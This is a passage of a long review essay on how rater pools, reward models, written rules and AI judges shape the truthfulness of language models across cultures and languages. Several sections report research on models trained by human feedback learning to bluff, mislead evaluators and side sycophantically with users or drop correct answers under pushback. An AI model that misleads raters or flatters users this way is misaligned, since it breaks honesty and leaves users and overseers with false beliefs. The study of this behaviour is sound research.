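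*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gave seven reward models multiple-choice survey questions and converted each model's scores into percentages, like poll results. It then compared these percentages with answers from 60 groups of Americans. The reward models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. These questions have no correct answers, so the comparison measures opinion, not truthfulness.

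This seems to conflict with the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found. Differences between the models can't fully explain the conflict, because both audits included UltraRM and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The method may be part of the explanation. Suppose a reward model gives two answers nearly equal scores, which convert to 55% and 45%. It will look closer to a group that splits 50–50 than to one that splits 90–10, even if the 90–10 group favors the same answer as the model. An audit of this kind can therefore rank the groups with the most internal disagreement as closest to the model.

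Elle found that the choice of reward model affected the overall match more than the choice of group did. The groups' ranking was fairly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For education, the correlation was only 0.42, so the finding about people with less schooling is one of the less reliable ones.

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) measured how often nine reward models preferred the same answer in a pair as PRISM's international participants did. The gap between the places with the highest and lowest agreement rates ranged from 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points across the models, and was statistically significant for eight of the nine.

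The researchers suggest that reward models learn the tastes of a few countries because those countries supply a disproportionate share of the preference data. That may be right, but they didn't test it. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, so people in Africa and Europe were often judging different kinds of answer. A reward model may also agree less with a group because the group's ratings are less consistent. And a gap between the best and worst of ten groups will look large if some groups are tiny. For one model, a 10.1-point gap between religions wasn't statistically significant.

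Li and colleagues also had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as if they belonged to various groups. Reward models tended to score the imitation American answers above the imitation Latin American or Middle Eastern ones. These imitations may be quite different from what people in those groups would say.

Li and colleagues compared what groups in PRISM said they wanted from a model. The groups differed most on values, creativity, safety and diversity. They differed less on factuality, which fits how widely participants valued it.

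To reduce the gaps, Li and colleagues retrained two reward models to give similar scores to answers attributed to different groups. For the Llama-based model, the average gap in agreement fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but its score on the reasoning part of a standard test for reward models also fell, from 94.5 to 86.1. Equal scores make sense for two opinions about marriage, but if one group believes that onions cure colds, giving that belief the same score as the view that they don't would make the model less truthful.

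A developer also can't rely on standard tests to reveal this kind of problem. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) audited five reward models for social bias and reached the conclusion in its title.

### How raters can teach a model to bluff

None of these experiments involved raters who were wrong. The clearest evidence that human ratings can make a model less truthful comes from research on raters who can't tell that an answer is false or who like it anyway.

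*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that people perceived fewer factual errors in answers written assertively. It also found early signs that training on human feedback makes a model more assertive. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that raters in Anthropic's early preference data were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

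The 2024 experiment in which RLHF taught a model to mislead people went further by following the effect through training. Its evaluators had only three to ten minutes per question. Later work suggests that the problem persists in newer models. The 2026 tests of reward models described earlier found the same bias against hedged answers in every model tested, and Shapira and colleagues worked out when a bias towards agreement will grow during training.

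Suppose a model doesn't know the answers to 100 questions and gets them all wrong. Raters approve 60 of its answers if it states them flatly, but only 30 if it hedges. Training for approval will teach the model to state its wrong answers flatly, even if no rater wants a dishonest model. Its approval on these questions will double, although it knows no more than before.

This part of the evidence has little to do with culture. The people in these experiments mostly worked in English, and Anthropic's preference data came mostly from Americans, so it is unclear how far raters elsewhere share the same weaknesses. If people everywhere are misled by confidence, as they seem to be by mentions of science, recruiting in more countries won't fix the problem, and a company would instead need to give its raters more time or evidence to check answers against.

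But a narrow rater pool could confine a model's bluffing to places the raters don't know. Suppose raters in Leeds approve 10% of flatly stated errors about pharmacies in Leeds, but 60% of those about pharmacies in Nairobi, where they can't spot the mistake. Suppose they also approve 30% of hedged errors about either city. Training for their approval would then reward the model for hedging about Leeds (30% against 10%) and for bluffing about Nairobi (60% against 30%). Users asking about Nairobi would be less likely to be warned that an answer might be wrong, although they need the warning more.

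This is speculation, and the numbers are invented. A model might learn one habit for both cities instead of treating them differently. But of all the ways a narrow pool might affect honesty, this one needs the fewest assumptions. It only requires people in Leeds and Nairobi to know different things, even if they have the same ideas of truth and lying.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied the raters' culture and then measured how honest the trained model was, although one could easily be missed in so large a literature. *CARE* (2025) comes fairly close, but it measured cultural awareness and general ability rather than honesty. It trained a version of Llama on people's preferences between answers to questions about culture, and the model's scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. It also found that models struggled most with questions about places smaller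 than a country, like the Nairobi pharmacy question.

Most of the methods needed for the experiment already exist. Researchers would recruit one pool of raters in Leeds and another in Nairobi, and show both the same questions and pairs of answers, in English, with the same instructions, pay and time limits. A third of the questions would be about Kenya, a third about Britain and a third about neither. For each pair, raters would say which answer they preferred and, separately, whether each answer was accurate and what a typical reader would conclude from it.

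The researchers would then divide each pool in half at random and train a copy of the model on each half. The two copies from Leeds would differ only by chance, as would the two from Nairobi. A difference between the cities would be meaningful only if it were clearly larger than the differences within each city. The researchers would have to repeat the procedure with several starting models, since Christian and colleagues showed how much depends on the starting model.

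The Nairobi copies probably won't know much more about Kenya, because ratings can make a right answer more likely only if the model sometimes gives it. LoRA, the usual way to train a model with limited computing power, adjusts a small set of added parameters and is also a poor way to teach facts. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) gives this as a likely reason why training on some preferences, such as accuracy, worked less well than training on style. Training a model to be concise cut the length of its answers by 60%. Ali and colleagues also used LoRA, so an experiment that copied their method could find no effect on accuracy just because of how the model was trained.

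Ratings can teach a model how to respond when it lacks the facts, so the researchers should study that behavior, for example by counting how often each copy states a wrong answer without hedging. If narrow rater pools encourage such answers, the Leeds copies should give more of them about Kenya and the Nairobi copies more about Britain. That pattern would be hard to explain otherwise. If one city's raters were simply more careful, their copies would give fewer unhedged wrong answers about both countries.

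Honesty should be tested separately from accuracy, because a confident mistake can be sincere. The researchers could use the MASK benchmark's method to check whether each copy contradicts its usual answers under pressure. They could also test whether answers mislead people by showing them to new readers in both cities and asking what those readers now believe. The softened onion answer might mislead readers in Leeds but not in Nairobi, and the researchers would not need an AI judge to decide who was right.

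The experiment could also vary the instructions. Half the raters in each city could follow a guide written in Leeds and the other half a guide written in Nairobi. If the guide made more difference than the city, companies would have been wrong to worry more about who the raters are than about who writes the guide.

The experiment would need to be larger than Ali and colleagues' test of general knowledge. If the copies were right about 70% of the time, reliably detecting a gap of three percentage points would take up to about 3,500 questions. Overcoming the influence of the starting model might also take around 100,000 preferences from each city. Ali and colleagues paid their participants a total of about $6,000, or $1.10 for each answer rated. At that rate, 100,000 preferences would cost about $110,000 per city, and more if raters had time to look things up.

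An AI company could easily afford that, and even a finding of no difference would be useful. If the Leeds and Nairobi copies differed no more than the two Leeds copies did, the company could stop tracking its raters' nationalities and spend the money on giving raters more time to check facts.

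## How truthful deployed models are across languages and countries

No one has yet trained matched models on raters from different countries, so the closest evidence comes from audits of finished models. An auditor asks a model the same questions in several languages, or asks it about several countries, and compares the answers. This can show that a model gives misleading answers more often in Basque than in English. Finding out why is harder, because the raters are only one of many things that could differ between the two languages. Many audits also use small open models, which researchers can inspect freely, instead of the largest commercial ones.

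### Whose misconceptions the standard test covers

Most audits of truthfulness take their questions from *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that three researchers wrote in English. They wrote questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief, tested them on GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. The test therefore covers misconceptions these three people had come across. Several questions concern American law, such as which relatives you can't marry in California.

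The researchers count a claim as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" is false even if many astrologers believe it. This standard is stricter than Anthropic's rule on explaining tarot cards.

Two outside researchers checked the test's answer key. One disagreed with it on 7 of 100 questions, and the other answered 250 questions and got 6% wrong according to the key. The test's writers suspect that some of these disagreements were the checkers' mistakes. Two checkers are too few to show whether people in Manila and Oxford would dispute different answers.

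### Errors by language

For *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues had professionals translate the questions into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. They kept the American content so that the versions would match, and the Basque version therefore still includes a question about burning the US flag. They tested six pairs of open models from Google and Meta. Each pair had a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version that the company had trained further to follow instructions. The answers were marked by an AI judge whose verdicts matched people's fairly well.

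| Language | Truthful answers, base models | Truthful answers, after further training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46% | 77% | 30 |
| Spanish | 52% | 72% | 21 |
| Catalan | 50% | 69% | 19 |
| Galician | 54% | 67% | 13 |
| Basque | 42% | 55% | 13 |

The base models' truthfulness scores in Spanish, Catalan and Galician are inflated because the test counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and the models gave such empty answers more often in those three languages. Comparing English with Basque is fairer, since about 94% of the base models' answers in those languages contained real information. Further training improved truthfulness by 30 points in English but only 13 in Basque.

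One would expect this result if companies collected their ratings mostly in English, but it can't be attributed to raters, because further training also includes example answers and some of the base models already struggled to understand Basque. When asked in Basque what happens if you cut an earthworm in half, every base model said you get two earthworms.

The trained models did much better on the 288 questions about universal facts than on the 529 that depend on a place or time. Calvo Figueras and colleagues describe another test, VeritasQA, which keeps the 288 universal questions and adds 65 new ones. This removes the American slant but also the local questions, where a narrow rater pool should do the most damage. Neither test covers misconceptions that are common in the Basque Country and rare in the United States.

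A newer commercial model shows little difference across widely spoken languages. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini 100 multiple-choice questions from *TruthfulQA* in each of six languages. These were English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese, which all have plenty of training text. The model answered between 73% (Russian) and 80% (French) of the questions correctly, and with so few questions each score is uncertain by about eight points.

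### Confidence, and whether readers believe it

A wrong answer does less harm if it sounds unsure and the reader notices. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied both how models express certainty and how people respond to it. They had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 exam questions in each of five languages, always with a phrase such as "I think" or "it's definitely". They then recruited people fluent in English and one of French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each language pair. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI answer, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

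| Language | GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | Confident answers that people relied on | Chance of a confident answer being wrong and relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Multiplying them assumes people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which is reasonable here because they never saw the answers themselves.

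GPT-4o hedged most of its answers in Japanese, as Japanese speakers often do. These hedges gave readers less protection than they might appear to, because the same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. A Japanese reader might take the hedged onion answer ("probably do very little") as a fairly firm statement. An English-speaking rater who read it in translation could approve of its caution but misjudge its effect on Japanese readers.

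GPT-4o also answered more of the exam questions correctly in English (81%) than in the other languages (76% to 78%), which may explain part of the difference in the first column. Rathi and colleagues suggest that English-heavy training text and human labels may have spread English patterns of overconfidence to other languages, but they didn't test this.

### Corrections that don't correct

Audits of sycophancy usually record whether a model goes along with a user's mistake. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) also recorded how models disagreed. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. In some prompts, the user asked directly whether the statement was true. In others, a student or professor mentioned it while asking for something to read on the subject.

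When users asked for reading material, the models pushed back in 65% of their answers. Overall, 29% of the answers mixed pushback with praise or agreement, often putting the agreement first. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most pushback was only indirect. One Hindi answer begins by offering to correct "one small thing", and the softened onion answer is similarly ambiguous. In an experiment with 300 people, the researchers found that such corrections may leave readers' false beliefs in place.

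The researchers had no information about the models' raters, so they couldn't test whether local raters had taught the models local manners. Linguists describe communication in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba as more indirect than in English or German, which would fit that explanation. But five of the seven models gave the most praise in Hindi, whereas linguists report that compliments are common in American English and more restrained in South Asia.

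A model may also agree with a false claim because it lacks the correct information in that language. Pokharel and Agrawal separated this from giving in to pressure by asking each question once without pressure and then challenging the answer, for example by saying that most people disagreed with it. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, abandoned 64% of its correct answers to the misconception questions in English but only 10% in Japanese, although it answered more of them correctly in English before being challenged. GPT-5.4 mini abandoned between 16% (in Russian) and 26% (in English).

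On these questions, those two models gave way most in English, as might well happen if raters working in English had taught models to give way. But Llama 3.1 8B gave way most in Russian, and on a test of general knowledge GPT-5.4 mini gave way most in Japanese, so there is no consistent pattern that the raters' influence could explain. Giving way can also correct a mistake. When a model changed a wrong first answer under pressure, the new answer was right 40% to 45% of the time.

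*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared how often six open models sided with the user in 38 languages. The tests mostly covered opinions, with some harmful requests, so they didn't measure truthfulness. All six models sided with the user more in less common languages such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese than in languages with abundant text, by 11 to 36 percentage points. Sycophancy was also higher where a model's software split words into more pieces. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, showed no such increase in the less common languages it was trained for, but it had the largest increase of any model in Khmer and the others it wasn't trained for. This suggests that training coverage matters, though coverage could mean text, example answers or ratings.

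Tests that use translated prompts may understate how much a model's truthfulness varies across languages and countries. In *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, Sattigeri (2026) wrote 50 English prompts that each offered a principled answer and a flattering one, then compared literal Hindi translations with versions set in Indian life. The published percentages for one model work out to no flattering choices in English, one in literal Hindi and eight in the adapted Hindi. The setting seems to have mattered more than the language, but rewriting a prompt can also make its flattering answer more tempting. Only 15 of the 50 prompts were factual, and the largest gaps were on requests for advice.

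### Facts that change with the language

Some questions have different accepted answers in different countries. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced BorderLines, which tests models with questions about who owns disputed territories. In one example, a model's answer was Spain when the question was in Spanish or English, and Morocco when it was in Arabic. Both answers present a dispute as settled, so at least one must misstate the territory's status.

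More recent models usually acknowledge a dispute, but whom they mention can vary by language. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, who had invented or discovered 21 things, and collected 75,896 answers in 12 languages. Only 4.6% of the answers named one person as a settled fact and left out all rivals. But models named Alexander Popov as a claimant to the invention of radio in 85% of Russian answers and 48% of answers in other languages. Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China centuries before Gutenberg, appeared in 98% of Chinese answers and 79% of others. The Wright brothers appeared in at least 98% of answers in every language.

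Each of these answers can be true and still mislead by omission. A student who asks about radio in English may never learn about the Russian claim. Guey and colleagues think the cause is text in each national language, though the length of a person's Wikipedia article in that language explained little of the difference. They didn't study raters. The effect remained when they removed any one of the 11 models, which came from Chinese, American and European companies, so one company's rater pool probably doesn't explain it.

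Who decides which answers are correct matters even more when governments disagree. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English, and only GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 got perfect, consistent scores in both. The scores measure agreement with the researcher's own criteria. Consistency between languages is easier to defend as a standard, but a model can give the same wrong answer in both languages.

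### Six explanations for one pattern

Suppose an auditor asks a model whether putting onions in your socks cures a cold, and the model answers bluntly in English but softens its answer in Filipino. One or more of the following could explain the difference.

| Possible cause | How it could soften the Filipino answer | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | The model has read less about colds in Filipino and is less sure of the facts | Test its knowledge of colds in both languages first |
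| Translation | The translator chose a word closer to "relieve" than "cure" | Ask again in several wordings |
| Local sources | Filipino websites recommend onions, and the model learned from them or found them in a search | Turn off search, or supply the same documents in both languages |
| Filters | Separate software blocks or rewrites health answers in one language | Run the model without the company's filters |
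| Company policy | Written rules tell the model to respect local customs | Compare models whose makers have different rules |
| Raters | Raters preferred softened answers in Filipino | Compare copies of the model before and after training on those ratings |

Translation probably has little effect on average scores but a large effect on individual examples. When GPT-4 translated the misconception questions into eight languages for *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer* (2024), native speakers accepted 96.4% of the translations. Calvo Figueras and colleagues found almost the same overall scores with machine and professional translations, but the verdict changed on about 100 of the 817 questions each time, often because of a single synonym. A striking difference between answers to one question in two languages is therefore weak evidence.

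Local sources can change a model's answers even when the model itself stays the same. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model looked up Wikipedia articles before answering the BorderLines questions. Its answers were most consistent across languages when it had articles in many languages, and more slanted when it had articles in only one. The 2026 paper extends the test to government-run news media, which often publish different material for readers at home and abroad. Even a model trained with an ideally balanced rater pool could give slanted answers if its search tool returned only local pages.

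Filters are hard to detect from outside. The Taiwan study lists censorship by the company's online service as one of four possible causes, along with training data, an international standard for country names, and deliberate propaganda. It recommends testing copies of the models on a researcher's own machine.

*Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) suggests as a rule of thumb that only certain patterns of inconsistency across languages plausibly come from fine-tuning, because developers have no reason to train a model towards an arbitrary pattern of answers. This is sensible for company policy, which somebody had to decide on, but it works less well for raters, whose shared habits could produce a pattern that nobody at the company wanted or noticed.

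### Before and after preference training

Comparing a model with its earlier version rules out several of these explanations. Both versions were trained on the same original text, and researchers can test both on the same translations, without filters or search.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven small open models from American, French and Chinese companies before and after the companies' further training. They described clashes between two countries to the models, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. This measures judgment of blame, not factual accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before the further training, but afterwards the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In six of the seven comparisons, the training moved the model in the direction expected from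 its maker's home region, though chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about one time in eight.

The title goes further than the evidence. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of example answers, human ratings, safety training and choice of data, because the companies don't disclose enough. The "humans" could be raters or a few employees writing a policy. The researchers also can't rule out that the base models already had these leanings and that training only made them visible on a multiple-choice test.

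*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of the ratings, because for three of its four chat models the study also had the version from just before preference training. It measured opinions, using 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. After the full training, all four models had moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Llama 2, for instance, started 2.5 points closer to Nigerian answers than to American ones and ended 3.5 points closer to American ones.

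But three of the four learned from GPT-4's preferences instead of people's. A shift towards American opinion evidently doesn't require human raters at that stage, although GPT-4 had learned from human ratings. The fourth, Llama 2 Chat, did learn from people, but Meta never released its intermediate version, so nobody outside Meta can separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of the example answers.

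Where Ryan and colleagues could separate training on example answers from the preference training that followed, the example answers sometimes had a much larger effect. In one task, models had to work out the secret word from transcripts of a guessing game. Training on example answers improved one model by 36 percentage points on games between American speakers, 28 on games between Nigerians and 20 on games between Indians. Preference training then made no significant difference. This task tests comprehension, but a model that understands Nigerian users less well will presumably also give them more wrong answers.

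They also examined the reward model behind one of the four, Starling. It scored answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag, and on average rated the United States above 99.4% of other countries. Its ranking of 19 countries closely matched how Americans rate them in Gallup polls. Yet the ranking of the chat model trained on its scores stayed close to that of the base model. Ryan and colleagues think this is probably because such questions hardly came up during preference training.

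That seems to conflict with the large shift in Qwen, but Alibaba's training may have included questions about countries, and Starling's probably didn't. If truthfulness works the same way, raters' beliefs about home remedies would affect a model mainly when its training prompts asked about home remedies. A company that wants to know whether its raters' nationality affects its model's answers about Kenyan pharmacies should first check how many of its training prompts mention them.

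## Other ways to decide what is truthful: public input, written rules and AI judges

A company worried about its rater pool can take some decisions away from raters without first measuring exactly how much harm the pool does. It can ask the public how its models should behave, write the rules itself or follow a government's. It can also have another AI model score the answers, or check them against published sources. In several of these approaches, people who rated answers years earlier still have some influence.

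### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, made an early attempt to use public input to train a chatbot. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for the chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. Anthropic turned the widely supported proposals into a set of principles, trained a small version of Claude on them, and compared it with a version trained on principles its own staff had chosen.

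The two sets shared about half of their ideas. The public's set put more weight on objectivity and included a principle favouring balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other model and did about as well on general knowledge and maths. These tests didn't measure whether either model misled people. Reflecting "all sides" is a risky rule for the onion question, where all the good evidence is on one side. Every participant was American, so the exercise only gave a say to more Americans.

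OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise. Its roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan, and originally came from more than 50. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. About a third lived in the United States. If the rest were spread evenly, each of the other 18 countries had about 37 participants, too few to show what Kenyans, for example, generally want.

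Without reading OpenAI's rules, each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best behaviour is a matter of opinion. Three of the four answers were written to express different realistic views, so participants didn't have to choose between near-copies. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings.

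Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty and objectivity. It was lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The disagreement over pseudoscience is the most relevant to truthfulness, since it concerns how a model should talk about beliefs without evidence. But participants were choosing how a model should answer, not judging whether its claims were true.

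The 80% figure is also hard to interpret because an AI model applied the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influences how this model interprets the Spec. If earlier raters had trained it to favor gentle corrections, and the participants also preferred them, the result would look like public support for OpenAI's honesty rules but would partly reflect agreement between new and earlier raters. OpenAI has published the data, so other researchers can repeat the comparison with a different model or compare results by participants' country.

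OpenAI's staff decided what to do with the results, so in Coyne's terms the participants gave evidence about public opinion but had no authority. The staff adopted some proposed changes, deferred others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. They concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left "cultural divides" for future research. They also weighed risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as mass political persuasion, and didn't check the final proposals with the people whose rankings had inspired them.

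Neither company put the facts to a vote, so it is a less serious problem that the public can be wrong about colds. A person can be mistaken about onions as a cold remedy and still have a reasonable view on whether a chatbot should correct her bluntly or gently. The more practical difficulty is that the company picks the questions. If none of the prompts is about home remedies, a thousand participants will have no effect on how the model handles that topic.

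### Rules written by companies

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids even white lies by default. In its example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the model must not assure him that she will. Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules out white lies too. Both companies hold their models to a stricter standard than many people hold each other to, including the Ecuadorians in Hardin's study who forgave friendly untruths. The main advantage of written rules over raters' instincts is that a rater who follows them has to set her own manners aside, whether she lives in Quito or Ohio.

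OpenAI's honesty rule is only a default, though, and a business that builds a product on the model can explicitly override it. In another example, a company tells its chatbot, Fred, to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, Fred claims not to be sure. OpenAI marks this reply as compliant but notes that using a model to mislead others may break its usage policies. So an OpenAI customer whom the user has never heard of may help decide how honest a model is.

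On contested subjects, the rules distinguish evidence from values. A model may explain that no factual evidence supports a theory or practice, but it shouldn't condemn that theory or practice wholesale or try to change the user's mind. The blunt onion answer should be acceptable under these rules, as long as it isn't contemptuous of people who use the remedy. The facts also mustn't change with the phrasing of the question, so a user who says her grandmother cured her with onions should get the same facts as a user who thinks the remedy is silly.

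OpenAI's examples also involve judgments. One is about the jirga, a council that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan under customary law. The approved answer describes its decisions as locally trusted and "culturally rooted", and adds that some rulings have been criticized for conflicting with national law or human rights standards. OpenAI rejects as judgmental an answer saying that modern courts should probably replace jirgas. That seems right for a model that is supposed to be objective. But an Afghan woman who had lost her inheritance at a jirga might think the approved answer overemphasizes local trust. Someone at OpenAI had to decide what to emphasize, just as a rater would have.

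Another example is about Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes the protests and massacre of 1989 and explains that China censors discussion of them. A refusal breaks the rules, and so does an answer that describes the square's monuments and public gatherings but leaves out 1989. Every sentence of such an answer could be true, but the omission makes it misleading. Raters find omissions of this kind hard to judge, but here the written rule makes clear that the answer is unacceptable.

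OpenAI also limits how far its own consumer products can adapt to a country. Unless the law requires it, local adaptation can't override any rule above the lowest level of authority. In the 2025 version, the rule against misleading users was above that level, but the rule that no topic is off limits was at the lowest level, so on a strict reading local adaptation could override it. Mowshowitz found that the October 2026 version didn't change the document's top commitments, which include the limit on local adaptation.

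The 2026 version adds a default that models should follow relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America. It keeps objectivity as a strong default. Users can ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. These defaults could conflict if blunt corrections are rude where the user lives, because a model that follows local norms might soften the onion answer until it misleads. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model to handle difficult cases. If he is right, a rater or an AI judge will have to decide those cases.

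Claude's constitution takes a similar approach to contested questions. Claude is meant to be balanced where people reasonably disagree, but to avoid false balance and state plainly what the evidence clearly shows. It is also meant to avoid flattening the world's diversity. The document's main author is Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, and colleagues wrote other parts. Anthropic describes it as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behavior, but acknowledges that Claude won't always live up to it (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026).

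One objection is that a few employees of two companies in San Francisco, a less international group than InstructGPT's raters, are writing rules for users everywhere. The companies can reply that anyone can read the rules and object to them, which isn't possible with thousands of unexplained rankings. A critic in Kabul can quote the jirga example and say what is wrong with it. When OpenAI published the 2026 version of its rules, it asked the public where they disagreed with the balance it had struck (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), but critics still have no vote.

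Written rules don't necessarily replace raters either. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* said the company intended to use the Spec as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers working on RLHF. Raters who apply a written rule still have to interpret it. Constantin notes that OpenAI's models "do not yet fully reflect" the 2026 rules, so auditing the rules is not enough to establish how the models behave.

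### Governments as authors of the standard

OpenAI's exception for legal compliance matters because some governments have their own definitions of acceptable output. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to take effective steps to make output more accurate and reliable. Providers that use human raters to label training data must also give them clear rules, train them and spot-check their work. A national standard on security that took effect in November 2025 adds more detailed requirements.

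On most subjects, such as onions, a Chinese model can be accurate without conflicting with official values. But it would very probably be illegal for a public chatbot in China to give OpenAI's approved answer about Tiananmen, however accurate that answer is. Recruiting raters from more countries wouldn't change that, because the raters would have to apply the same rules.

In the United States, a presidential order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. Models must be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be neutral and nonpartisan. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma to avoid. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies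 how to put these principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

The order applies to government purchases, not to chatbots the public uses, though a company may not want to train a separate model for one customer. It also lets companies show that they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as their specifications. A company can therefore use rules it wrote for itself as part of its evidence that it meets the government's standard.

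Governments are poor judges of neutrality because they have an interest in how models describe them. Neutrality is also hard to measure. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models on apolitical facts and still found a left lean, so an official who saw the same lean in a commercial model couldn't tell from the scores alone whether it was deliberate. Defenders of such rules can answer that voters can remove an elected government, while nobody elected the raters or the people who wrote the Model Spec. That is a fair defense of the American order, which a later president can revoke, but it does little to support the Chinese measures.

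### Whose judgments an AI judge reproduces

A company can also replace many of its raters with an AI judge, which is cheap and isn't affected by fatigue. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested whose judgments such a judge reproduces. It used 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, much smaller than the best commercial ones. The models rated the politeness of workplace emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. The study didn't cover truthfulness, and it recorded the human raters' gender, age, race and education but not their country.

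The researchers had 43,402 human ratings of 7,210 texts, all on five-point scales. They compared how a group's ratings were spread across the scale, not just their average, with the probabilities the model gave to each point. For example, four men and four women rated a comment about politicians telling women what to do with their bodies. Two men gave it a 2 and two gave it a 3. Two women gave it a 1, one a 3 and one a 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, but the women disagreed much more.

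The researchers measured the difference between two sets of ratings by calculating how far the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one set into the other. Here that distance is one point per person. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is four points, so the similarity score is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75, where 1 means the sets are identical.

When not told whose view to take, the models were closest to White raters and to raters with a college degree. They were almost equally close to men and women. The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-trained ones. A gap of 0.047 is equivalent to moving about 19% of the ratings by one point. Occhipinti and colleagues write in one place that most of the instruction-trained models were closer to White raters, and in another that all of them were.

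So an AI judge that nobody has given a background still has something like one. Telling models to answer as a particular kind of person helped 10 of the 11 base models but only 5 of the 12 instruction-trained ones, the kind companies use as judges. When told to answer as a member of a group, these models on average got closer to White raters and to men, but further from Black and Asian raters and from women. The largest loss was on offensiveness, where asking for a Black woman's view lowered the similarity score by 0.087.

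The profiles seem to have brought out stereotypes. The table below shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far some groups' average ratings were from everyone's average and how far the profile moved the instruction-trained models.

| Profile | What the model rated | Real difference | Change in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Woman | Offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
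| White | Offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | Politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Women found the comments about as offensive as everyone else did, but the models predicted that women would be more offended. Asian raters found the emails slightly less polite than average, but the models' predictions for them shifted toward more polite.

Stereotypes can't fully explain the result for the Black profile, though. If a model had started at the general average, it would have been 0.052 too low for Black raters, and moving up by 0.080 would have brought it closer, to 0.028 too high. Since the match got worse instead, the models were probably already rating the comments as too offensive before they received a profile, and the profile raised their ratings further. On politeness, the models started too low (0.38, compared with 0.58 for people), so raising their ratings often improved the match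 whether or not the change suited the group.

Larger models matched people better overall but were no better at using profiles. The problem may therefore not disappear as models improve, although the models tested were all much smaller than the largest commercial ones.

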